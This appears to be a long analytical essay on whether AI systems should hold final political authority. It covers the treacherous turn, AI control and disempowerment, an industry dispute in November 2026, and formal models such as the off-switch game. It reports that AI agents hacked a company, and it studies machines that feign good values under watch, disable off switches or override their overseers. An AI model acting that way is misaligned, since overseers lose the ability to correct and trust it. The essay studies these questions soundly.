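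People who want to picture a success often turn to the Culture, the interstellar society in Iain Banks's novels that is looked after by godlike AIs called Minds. Obsolete points out that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei have all cited the novels as a guiding vision. The Culture's humans live long, rich and free lives. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks even gives them direct democracy, in which anyone can call a vote on any issue. But the Minds do most of the planning and understand far more than the voters. In *The Player of Games* (1988), machines working for the Culture trick and blackmail a man into a mission and hide its real purpose from him. It isn't clear, then, that the citizens' votes give them final authority. The citizens also never need to ask how anyone knows the Minds are good, because Banks wrote them that way.

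### Checking a machine's values and undoing mistakes

Developers can test how a system behaves, but a system with good values and one that behaves well because people are watching will pass the same tests. A machine with bad aims has reason to cooperate while it is weak and to stop once nobody can resist it, a danger Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". A long record of good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of good values than it seems. The most important evidence is how the system acts when nobody can stop it, which people would see only after giving it the final say.

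Defenders of handover can reply that nobody verifies a president's values either, and some presidents have indeed turned out badly. But a president serves a fixed term, depends on officials who may refuse an order, and has a human mind, which other people have long experience of judging. Researchers may eventually learn to read an AI system's aims from its internal workings, which would answer much of the objection that its values can't be verified. They can't yet do so reliably enough to justify entrusting a government to one. The conduct of current systems isn't reassuring either. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

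Anthropic makes a similar argument to its own model, Claude. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, and to put this above its other ethical judgments if they conflict. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being corrected or shut down.

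The main reason Anthropic gives is that its training methods are imperfect. A version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and fix the problem before it spreads. This means Claude should hold back even when resisting human control really would be right. Anthropic accepts this drawback because people can't check an AI's motives and reasoning well. Claude might have evidence that people lack and be right about what it shows, but Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that people can trust on the evidence they do have. A related reason comes from a formal model known as the off-switch game, in which a machine unsure of what people want can do better by letting them stop it.

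Leaving the final say with people may be worth the lost benefits even when an AI system's values are probably good. Suppose the chance that they are good is 95 percent, and that letting the system overrule people brings a benefit if they are good and does harm if they are not. The expected benefit is greater than the expected harm only if the harm is less than nineteen times as large as the benefit. A 95 percent chance is far too low if the benefit is getting a better health policy ten years early and the harm is permanent misrule.

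Reversibility matters so much in the argument because a mistake does much less harm if people can take the power back. Anthropic says in its constitution that it expects to give AI systems more room to act as trust in them grows, but it treats irrevocable power as a much larger step and wants to avoid taking that step now wherever possible. This is a reason to delay rule by AI, not a permanent objection to it. Someone who shares Alexander's fear of where human politics is heading could answer that delay may also be fatal. That answer is fair, but it requires confidence that waiting is more dangerous than a mistake nobody could correct, and at present nobody can estimate either danger well.

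### Is self-government worth having when it decides worse?

Even if engineers solve the verification problem and the AI really is good, giving it the final say could leave people permanently without power. In a New York Times column, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China the world's leading power by an enormous margin. Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work. But they would no longer understand or influence much of what happened in the world, and they could never get their power back. He thinks the builders of AI are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

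Many people would hesitate to press the button, which suggests that they value control for more than its results. They might also distrust the Chinese government, even if Klein promises them the benefits. Alexander thinks discomfort about AI rulers comes instead from a nationalist wish to see one's own kind in charge. He points out that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama cannot have cared much about having a president who looked like them.

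But those voters could also have removed Obama four years later, and they could value that power without caring about his ancestry. If Claude won an election for a fixed term under a constitution that people could enforce, the voters might keep final authority. Alexander's proposal is more troubling when he combines it with his plan for an army of AI soldiers, because removing the president would then depend on whether those soldiers agreed.

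Obsolete, a critic of the industry, generously states the other side's comparison, in which machines could become so capable that letting humans run things would feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. Adults can reasonably keep the child away from the controls, but they are supposed to use their authority to prepare her to do without it, and she can leave at eighteen. People under a permanent machine government would never gain that independence. They would also get less practice at what Mill thought people learn from sharing power, such as listening to opponents and answering for a bad choice.

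People can accept an AI's help without giving it the last word, which weakens the argument that refusing AI systems the final say leads to avoidable deaths. A parliament can require hospitals to use a diagnostic system that outperforms doctors, and repeal the law if the system starts to fail. Even when there is no time for human approval, as in stopping a fast cyberattack, a legislature can authorise a machine in advance to act within limits. Self-government can still lead to avoidable deaths when the public rejects good advice, whether that advice comes from a person or a machine.

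### Holding a machine to account

A machine ruler would be hard to hold accountable. Its explanations might not describe what caused its decisions. Imposing consequences would be harder still, because fines and prison sentences don't work on software, and the threat of removal works only while people can carry it out.

A supporter could say that punishment exists to restrain selfish rulers, so a ruler with no desires doesn't need it. This addresses deterrence, but accountability also helps people discover honest mistakes. Human judges have different prejudices, so an appeal usually reaches someone who doesn't share those of the first judge. If copies of one model hear both the case and the appeal, a shared blind spot can lead to the same mistake in both. Using models from different companies would help, unless the companies had trained them on much the same material.

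People could instead hold the company that built the AI system responsible. Doing so would assume that the company controls the system that governs them, which may well be true.

### Builders and readings of the public will

Whoever trains an AI ruler chooses its values, or at least how it learns them, and whoever can retrain it can change those values. Giving an AI system the final say might therefore let a few executives or officials rule through it. People who see AI government as an escape from human ambition need to explain how the system would become independent of its makers, and they also face the problem that nobody could correct it if it did.

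Alexander takes the human side of this danger more seriously than many critics of handover do. AI could replace the workers and soldiers whose power to refuse has so far held back would-be tyrants in democracies. A president with an obedient machine army could stage a coup at any time, and if several officials had to approve each order, they could conspire to do the same. Alexander therefore suggests AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any person. He calls this "Kemalist AI", and it is the mildest of five proposals. Parekh lists the others, in order, as President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

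Turkey's army regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic, and it removed elected governments several times in the republic's name. Soldiers who are loyal to a principle have to decide what it requires, and machine soldiers would too. But soldiers who obey anyone with the right password are a frightening alternative. Anthropic tries for something in between by asking Claude, in its constitution, to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. A refusal is much less dangerous than a coup, since an AI that only refuses cannot rule anyone. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so the protection against Anthropic depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep it.

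Letting the public choose the AI's goals might seem to solve this problem. Alexander's "Parliament of Angels" would give every citizen an AI representative trained on essays, a questionnaire or the views of a favourite pundit. The representative would negotiate and vote as the citizen would if better informed, and the citizen could override it. A simpler scheme would replace the representatives with a single system that infers the collective will from what people say and do.

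Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud (2025) argue against giving binding force to AI readings of what the public wants in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*. They point out that opinion polls have never simply recorded existing preferences, because what people say they want depends on the question, the choices on offer and the setting in which they decide. They think AI can help people discover where they might agree and make sense of a large debate, but they warn against treating its output as the decision or using it to justify a decision afterwards.

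Suppose a council skips a vote on closing the town's hospital because a system can predict the result with 99 percent accuracy. Without a campaign, nurses would lose the chance to change people's minds, and residents wouldn't have to answer to their neighbours for how they voted. The prediction describes the town before any of this could happen. The losing side would also have to trust the model instead of being able to count the ballots. Alexander's override answers part of this objection, as long as citizens follow their representatives' actions closely enough to know when to use it.

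### Losing control without a decision to give it up

All of these arguments assume that someone will propose a handover and someone else can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without ever facing such a decision, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting and shopping, but they have much more influence because the institutions need them. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in each role, institutions can do well while the people in them do badly. A government funded by taxes on automated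 firms has less reason to educate its citizens or fear their strikes. States funded by oil revenue are a partial comparison, since they often depend less on their populations and listen to them less.

The losses could also reinforce each other. Firms that no longer need workers could spend their profits on changing the law, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept the change. Each step would look sensible to whoever took it, because a company or country that kept slower humans in the job would fall behind its rivals. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes a similar point in remarks quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. Roon says that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organisations that bet on machines have succeeded, and that they end up giving more of themselves to the process whatever their original goals.

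The obvious objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people and help them keep their influence. It might, but each system would work for a particular owner, and an owner who knows that everyone is losing control may still profit from automating first. Stopping this would take a collective decision, and the institutions that make such decisions are among those becoming less dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't measure it, so their work doesn't establish how fast this would happen or whether governments would react in time. It does show why even a sincere promise never to hand over power isn't enough to keep that power.

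### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 AI executives began to argue publicly about handing control to machines. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, argued against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Ball turned the lecture into an essay for OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. He later told Axios that some people do think it good. The consensus he describes still doesn't show that the industry wants a handover,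 because it includes people who are only resigned to one.

Ball's alternative also has problems. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, Ball would consider restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer thinks this would create a monopoly for a few companies, presumably including OpenAI. Most people would then have no part in controlling AI, even though humans would remain in control.

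Altman wrote on X in early November that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this should ultimately constrain AI progress. The Tribune reports that he also opposed a future in which humans perform whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward. He didn't name anyone, but the wording resembles a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which mentions the possibility of an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

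In an interview with The New York Times on 18 November, Altman called giving AI control a "terrible idea" and said that Silicon Valley increasingly contemplates or advocates it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He added that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. The Straits Times also quotes him as saying that offering people a cure for cancer in return for losing all control and voice is "a terrible sales pitch". This remark is about what the public will accept, and someone who favoured handing control to AI could agree with it.

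In a 22 November post quoted by Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and called on the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should step in.

The Axios report of 25 November focused the dispute on Anthropic. Mills wrote that rival executives were pushing back against "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The evidence that this view is common comes from unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who later in the report describe a consensus among "some employees". Mills doesn't say how many employees hold the view or name any of them.

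The report also mentions a company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which emerged in litigation. Obsolete attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and gives a longer version, in which the phrase appears in brackets in a question about the company's vision for the coming years. According to thezvi, the slide comes from a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy. It may well have been a joke, and at most it shows how one person was thinking three years earlier.

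Amodei's own words are better evidence of whether he wants AI to rule. He told The New York Times in February 2026 that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. But Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, which suggests that he doesn't want AI to rule.

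An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and Amodei replied on X the same day. He wrote that he rejects government by AI on principle and had warned against AI companies usurping power, which would include usurping it to give it to an AI. He added that if he favoured handover, he would say so openly, as he has with other unpopular views. He accused some rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans.

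The Straits Times observes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, though he did defend one of them, about autonomous weapons. He left out the statement about turning over safety-critical cases and the passage about AI systems rewarding humans. The blogger thezvi, who opposes handover, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, also disavowed the "silent consensus". None of this settles what other employees believe, and everyone involved had something to gain. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, which had listed on the stock market a week earlier and whose shares fell below their listing-day price on the day of the post (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

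### When automated tasks add up to government

Amodei's defence relies on his distinction between governing and doing tasks, which works for most of his examples. An AI that designs a cancer drug doesn't decide who may sell it or whether a patient must take it. His phrase "life-critical, safety-critical cases" is less clear, because it covers both a system that lands aircraft and one that orders a city into quarantine. Both could save lives, but only the second would command people who had not agreed to it. An AI that distributed an economy's resources would be governing in any ordinary sense of the word, even if its programmers called this an allocation task.

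AI can also end up governing through a series of tasks that don't look like government individually. A ministry might use AI to decide disability benefit claims, then to hear appeals because the backlog is long, then to draft the rules because the old ones were confusing, and finally to write the minister's monthly report. The minister could still overrule the system on any point. But everything she knew about its performance would come from the system itself, and the officials who could have told her otherwise would have left. Voting her out might not change how claims are decided.

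Whether this has happened depends less on how many tasks are automated than on whether people outside the system can find its mistakes without relying on it, and whether they can stop it with consequences they would accept. The ministry could automate nearly every claim and still pass this test if it kept enough independent doctors and officials to recheck a sample and take over in an emergency. It could fail with far fewer automated decisions if the same AI also did all the checking. Keeping those people is expensive, and they will look unnecessary as long as the system works well.

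Building AI is the hardest case. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be. According to The Straits Times, the company said in its stock market filing that each new Claude model speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Engineers may still choose the goals and check the results. If they also come to depend on Claude to check the results, their position will resemble the minister's.

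On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and letting companies pass the first one only if people can still monitor the models.

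Such a cap would help with verification, since people are more likely to understand a system that isn't far more capable than they are. It would help much less with the ministry, because an AI of ordinary intelligence can process benefit claims and write reports. It would also work only if every leading developer complied. thezvi thinks no AI company has a workable plan for superintelligence that avoids handover, and the only real alternative he knows of is not to build it.

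Thezvi also describes a more modest proposal from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would reveal little about whether an AI's values are good, but they could show officials how much of the work people still do while enough people remain to take back the automated work.

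## Formal models of flawed voters, flawed overseers and removable rulers

Everyone in these disputes agrees that people make mistakes. What follows depends partly on mathematical questions, such as how far a group can make up for its members' errors, or how bad an overseer must be before a machine does better to ignore her. Three simple models give exact answers under their assumptions. The numbers in the examples are illustrative and don't measure how often real voters or overseers go wrong.

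### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved that a group of mediocre judges can decide very well. He assumed that one of two options is correct, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises toward 100 percent as the group grows.

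If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 55 percent of the time, a majority vote of about 71 voters is as accurate as one expert who is right 80 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. So an expert can be much more accurate than any single voter and still be less accurate than the majority.

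The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single voter when each voter is right less than half the time. Three voters who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority 35.2 percent of the time, and 1,001 voters at 45 percent are almost certain to choose wrongly. This is why the consistent errors Caplan reported are more damaging than random guesses, which would leave the decision to the voters who knew something.

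*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are, a priori, very unlikely to hold for independent voters unless their votes are weighted accurately enough by competence. Everyone would keep at least one vote under this weighting, so it is close to Mill's scheme and open to Estlund's objection to that scheme.

A group's average competence doesn't determine its reliability either. *More, better or different?* (2024) illustrates this with a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. If three jurors are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right 78.4 percent of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right only 10 percent of the time, the average is still 70 percent, but the majority verdict is always right.

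Independence is harder to defend than competence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are still correlated when voters have seen the same evidence or think in the same concepts. Suppose each voter is right 65 percent of the time on the four questions in five where the evidence is sound, and 15 percent of the time on the fifth, where it is misleading. Each voter's average accuracy is 55 percent. A large crowd gets nearly every question with sound evidence right and nearly every question with misleading evidence wrong, so its accuracy stays near 80 percent however many more people join. A million such voters do only as well as the expert, whom 71 independent voters with the same average accuracy could match.

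The correlation between any two voters in this example is only about 0.16, and correlation alone doesn't determine how accurate the crowd is. If voters are instead right 75 percent of the time on half the questions and 35 percent on the other half, the average and the correlation stay the same, but a large crowd is right only half the time, less often than a single voter. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the general point in a review of work by Krishna Ladha, who extended the theorem to correlated votes. Ladha also found that dependence can make the majority more accurate when different groups tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed.

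Theorists often model shared influence as an opinion leader who sways individual voters. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates such models into correlations. A small following can be enough to decide a vote. Suppose voters who think for themselves are right 55 percent of the time and the rest copy the leader. When the leader is wrong, only 55 percent of the independent voters vote correctly, and they are no longer a majority once more than about 9 percent of the electorate copies the leader. Above that share, a large electorate is right only when the leader is. A popular television channel could easily have that much influence.

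Panels of experts or machines face the same problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote splits 8–6. If p is each adviser's chance of being right, q the chance of being wrong and d the margin in votes, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), regardless of the panel's size. In a national referendum where each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the formula would make a margin of 100 votes among millions almost conclusive. That is implausible, mainly because voters aren't independent, and fourteen copies of one AI model wouldn't be independent either.

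The theorem's two main premises, that voters are independent and that they do better than chance, also conflict. An analyst can restore independence by considering each state of the shared evidence separately, but in some states the evidence misleads and voters do worse than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, conclude that the theorem gets its infallible crowd from unjustified premises. They defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable, which holds if voters' chance of being right is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by that margin.

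That is a reason to prefer a large electorate to a small one drawn from the same public. It doesn't show whether the public judges better than specialists, and it doesn't apply to choices with no correct answer, such as how much growth to give up for liberty.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 that seems to turn people's differences into an advantage, and summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, problem-solvers search a finite set of solutions for the best one. They pass a solution from one to another, and each solver either improves it or leaves it alone. Every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, but whenever one does, another can make progress.

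*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example. Four solutions, A to D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One solver moves from A to B and from C to D but gets stuck at B. Another moves from B to C but gets stuck at A and C. Averaged over all starting points, the first scores 0.75 and the second about 0.69. Two copies of the better solver that start at A stop at B. The two different solvers together reach D from every starting point, moving through B and C when they start at A.

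The theorem compares a group drawn at random from a big pool with an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. It states that, with probability one, the random group outperforms the group of the best at some group sizes. Page later recommended diversity to companies in *Making the Difference*, and according to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, the result appeared in a brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces.

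Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, uses the theorem to argue for democracy. She argues that because nobody knows which problems a country will face, nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need, so the easiest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone. In passages that Romaniega quotes, she writes that a random group of people who think differently can beat "a bunch of Einsteins". She also tells Brennan that one more uninformed voice will at most delay a deliberation, because discussion weeds out bad arguments.

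The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. Their assumptions allow two solutions to be equally good, so a group can pass back and forth between them without reaching the best one. Ruling out ties repairs the proof, but Thompson thinks the repaired theorem is trivial. It assumes that the whole group always succeeds and the best member sometimes fails, and concludes that the group does better than that member.

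The "best individuals" in the theorem are copies of a single solver, and by assumption extra copies add nothing. Thompson illustrates this with a die. Suppose there are six solvers, each available in unlimited copies, and each roll picks one. Fifty rolls will very probably pick each of the six at least once. Ten thousand rolls will very probably include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same. The random fifty win because they include the best solver and five different helpers. Employers and countries don't choose from pools that contain many copies of the same person.

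Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which ten search procedures chosen at random beat the ten best of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result but rejected their explanation that diversity caused it. In one run, the random ten scored 131 on Hong and Page's measure of diversity and the best ten scored 120. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should have done best, but the groups she built with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median random group.

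Romaniega adds that the theorem's assumptions make the diverse group reach the best solution every time and without dissent, though Landemore says that deliberation rarely produces unanimity. He proves a rival theorem in which the abler group outperforms the diverse one when members can disagree and the diverse group is slightly less able. He doesn't think we can learn much about society from his own theorem either, but it shows how strongly the original result depends on the assumption that nobody ever makes a solution worse.

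A related formula is correct but easy to misuse. The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Landemore infers that differences among voters matter just as much as ability. But changing the variance usually changes the individual errors too. For example, if the true value is 10, guesses of 8 and 12 average exactly 10, while the more diverse guesses of 8 and 16 average 12.

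Landemore's point about uncertainty doesn't depend on the theorem. A country that excludes some of its citizens may later need what only they know, much as Dewey's shoemaker needs the wearer to tell him where the shoe pinches. Whether that knowledge outweighs the mistakes they add probably depends on the task. Governments have to estimate quantities and solve hard technical problems. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more for the first and ability mattered more for the second.

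### The off-switch game

Landemore and Condorcet ask whether many people can outdo an expert. When the expert is a machine, one person may have to decide whether to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has reason to let that person do so.

In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure whether the action would. If the human is perfectly rational, she switches the robot off exactly when the action would harm her. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her, because it can learn which from her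 decision.

Real overseers err. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting alone yields 9 − 4 = 5 on average. If the overseer makes the wrong call at rate e, in good and bad cases alike, waiting yields:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 40 × e = 9 − 13e

Waiting beats acting alone as long as e is below 4/13, or about 31 percent. An overseer who is wrong almost a third of the time is still worth listening to, because the large losses she prevents outweigh the smaller gains she blocks. If the bad outcome were −80, the limit would rise to 47 percent.

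Now suppose the machine puts the chance of the bad case at 1 percent. By its estimate, acting alone is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.3e, so it waits only if the overseer errs less than about 4 percent of the time. If the true chance is still 10 percent and the overseer errs 10 percent of the time, the machine acts alone and gets 5 on average, whereas waiting would have averaged 7.7. It makes this mistake with any overseer whose error rate is between about 4 and 31 percent, even though its only goal is to benefit her.

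The machine here reasons by the argument from flawed judgment, and its only error is its estimate of its own reliability. An overconfident company board could dismiss a regulator by the same calculation.

Whether an overseer is worth waiting for also depends on which mistakes she makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If she blocked 27 percent of the good actions but let through only 2 percent of the bad ones, waiting would still yield about 6.5. A measured error rate for human overseers is therefore of little use in deciding whether to wait unless it separates the two kinds of mistake.

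Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want can't propose a useful action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between a robot that resists correction and one that is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. Uncertainty isn't always enough to make a machine allow people to switch it off, and in some cases the machine shouldn't allow it. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has good reason not to offer the child an off switch.

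The game also leaves out time and other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that could learn about people's wishes in other ways might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to a long series of orders. A robot that always obeys can't do better than the person who commands it. A robot that infers what she wants from her orders, and acts on that, does at least as well in every round, and better over time if she makes mistakes. The worse her judgment, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, although the robot takes longer to learn what she wants. This result supports the argument from flawed judgment, but it depends on the robot having the right model of her.

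In simulations, Milli and colleagues varied the list of things the robot thought a person might care about. When they added irrelevant items, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a robot that followed every order. When they left out items that mattered, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than the fully obedient robot. For example, a city-planning machine that didn't know people value their old neighbourhoods would treat their objections as errors.

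Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. The robot obeys during a trial period and checks how often it would have followed a person's first order if it had relied on its own model. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until people can trust the robots' models.

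Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this protects only against errors the designers foresaw. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer wrote a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The faulty robot then sometimes values an action at 54 when its true value to the human is −50. The robot has no doubt about the formula, so it goes ahead even when ordered to stop. This happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, more than the human could otherwise gain from the game.

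Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown command makes the game worth playing again, with an average value of 0.9. But the robot may find a way to avoid situations where the human can press the button. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't help, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly. Carey wants a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify. It should still work when much of the system is faulty, and the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

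*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a machine that resists correction to an employee who is crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him. An employer would be unwise to rely on that employee's promise to leave when asked. Voters would be just as unwise to rely on a ruler's promise to step down, so they have reason to want elections that the ruler can't cancel.

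### Rulers whom voters can remove

Popper's case for removable rulers requires only modest judgment from voters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each new ruler has a 70 percent chance of being good. A good ruler adds 1 to the country's welfare each term, and a bad one subtracts 1. After each term, voters mistakenly keep a bad ruler 40 percent of the time and remove a good one 20 percent of the time.

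One permanent ruler is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a term on average, or 4 over ten terms. With removal, the first term is worth the same. After each term, a good ruler stays with probability 0.8 or is replaced by another good one with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the next ruler is good with probability 0.94. A bad ruler is replaced by a good one with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The chance of having a good ruler rises from 70 percent in the first term to 78.4 percent in the second and 82.8 percent in the third, and it approaches 87.5 percent. Ten terms with removal are worth about 6.8 on average.

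The general condition is easy to derive. Let q be the chance that a new ruler is good, b the rate at which voters remove bad rulers, and g the rate at which they remove good ones. In the second term the chance of having a good ruler is:

q(1 − g) + qgq + (1 − q)bq = q + q(1 − q)(b − g)

This is higher than q whenever b is greater than g, meaning that voters remove bad rulers more often than good ones. In the long run, the odds of having a good ruler are the odds that a new ruler is good multiplied by b/g, so in the example 7 to 3 becomes 7 to 1. If voters dismissed rulers at random, for instance because of the weather, they would do as well on average as they would with a permanent ruler.

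A defender of guardianship can reply that philosophers or experts would choose the permanent ruler more carefully. In this model, they would have to find one who was good with a probability of about 84 percent to match the imperfect voters. That isn't impossible, but the ruler would also have to stay good. Changing the assumptions changes the ten-term totals a good deal:

| Assumptions | Removable rulers | One permanent ruler |
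|---|---|---|
| Voters remove 60% of bad rulers and 20% of good ones | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Voters remove 30% of bad rulers and 25% of good ones | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Voters remove 10% of bad rulers and 20% of good ones | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Removal at 60% and 20%, and a good ruler who stays has a 5% chance of turning bad after each term | 5.7 | 1.2 |

Making rulers removable does harm when bad rulers are better than good ones at keeping office. That can happen even if voters judge well, because a bad ruler may control the press or the vote count. But even a small risk that power corrupts makes a permanent ruler much less attractive.

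So far the model has included no loss from changing rulers. If voters remove 60 percent of bad rulers and 20 percent of good ones, a country changes rulers about 2.4 times in ten terms, so removal loses its advantage if the loss from each change exceeds about 1.2, slightly more than a good ruler adds in a term. If voters remove 30 percent of bad rulers and 25 percent of good ones, rulers change nearly as often but the benefit is much smaller, and a loss of about 0.2 per change is enough to cancel it. The harm from turnover is therefore a serious objection mainly where voters can barely tell good rulers from bad.

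The possibility of an irreversible disaster is a more serious objection. If each term under a bad ruler carries a 10 percent chance of one, the risk over ten terms is about 20 percent with a permanent ruler and 14 percent with removable ones, so removal still helps. But if every bad ruler causes the disaster in his first term, the risk is 30 percent with a permanent ruler and about 60 percent with removable ones. Voters can't dismiss a bad ruler before the disaster, and each time they dismiss a good one by mistake, the replacement brings another 30 percent risk.

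Defenders of guardianship are right about that case, though few people would want a 30 percent chance of disaster either. A country in that position needs a check that works before the ruler acts. If the disastrous act required the consent of two permanent rulers, each with an independent 30 percent chance of being bad, the risk would fall to 9 percent. If one person had picked both rulers for the same reasons, the risk could be close to 30 percent again.

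## Experiments on human judgment and on people who can overrule machines

The models so far use invented error rates. Researchers have measured real ones since the 1950s, usually by giving a person and a formula the same information and checking later which predicted better. The results challenge both the argument from flawed judgment and the view that a human should be in charge of every machine.

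### Clinicians and formulas

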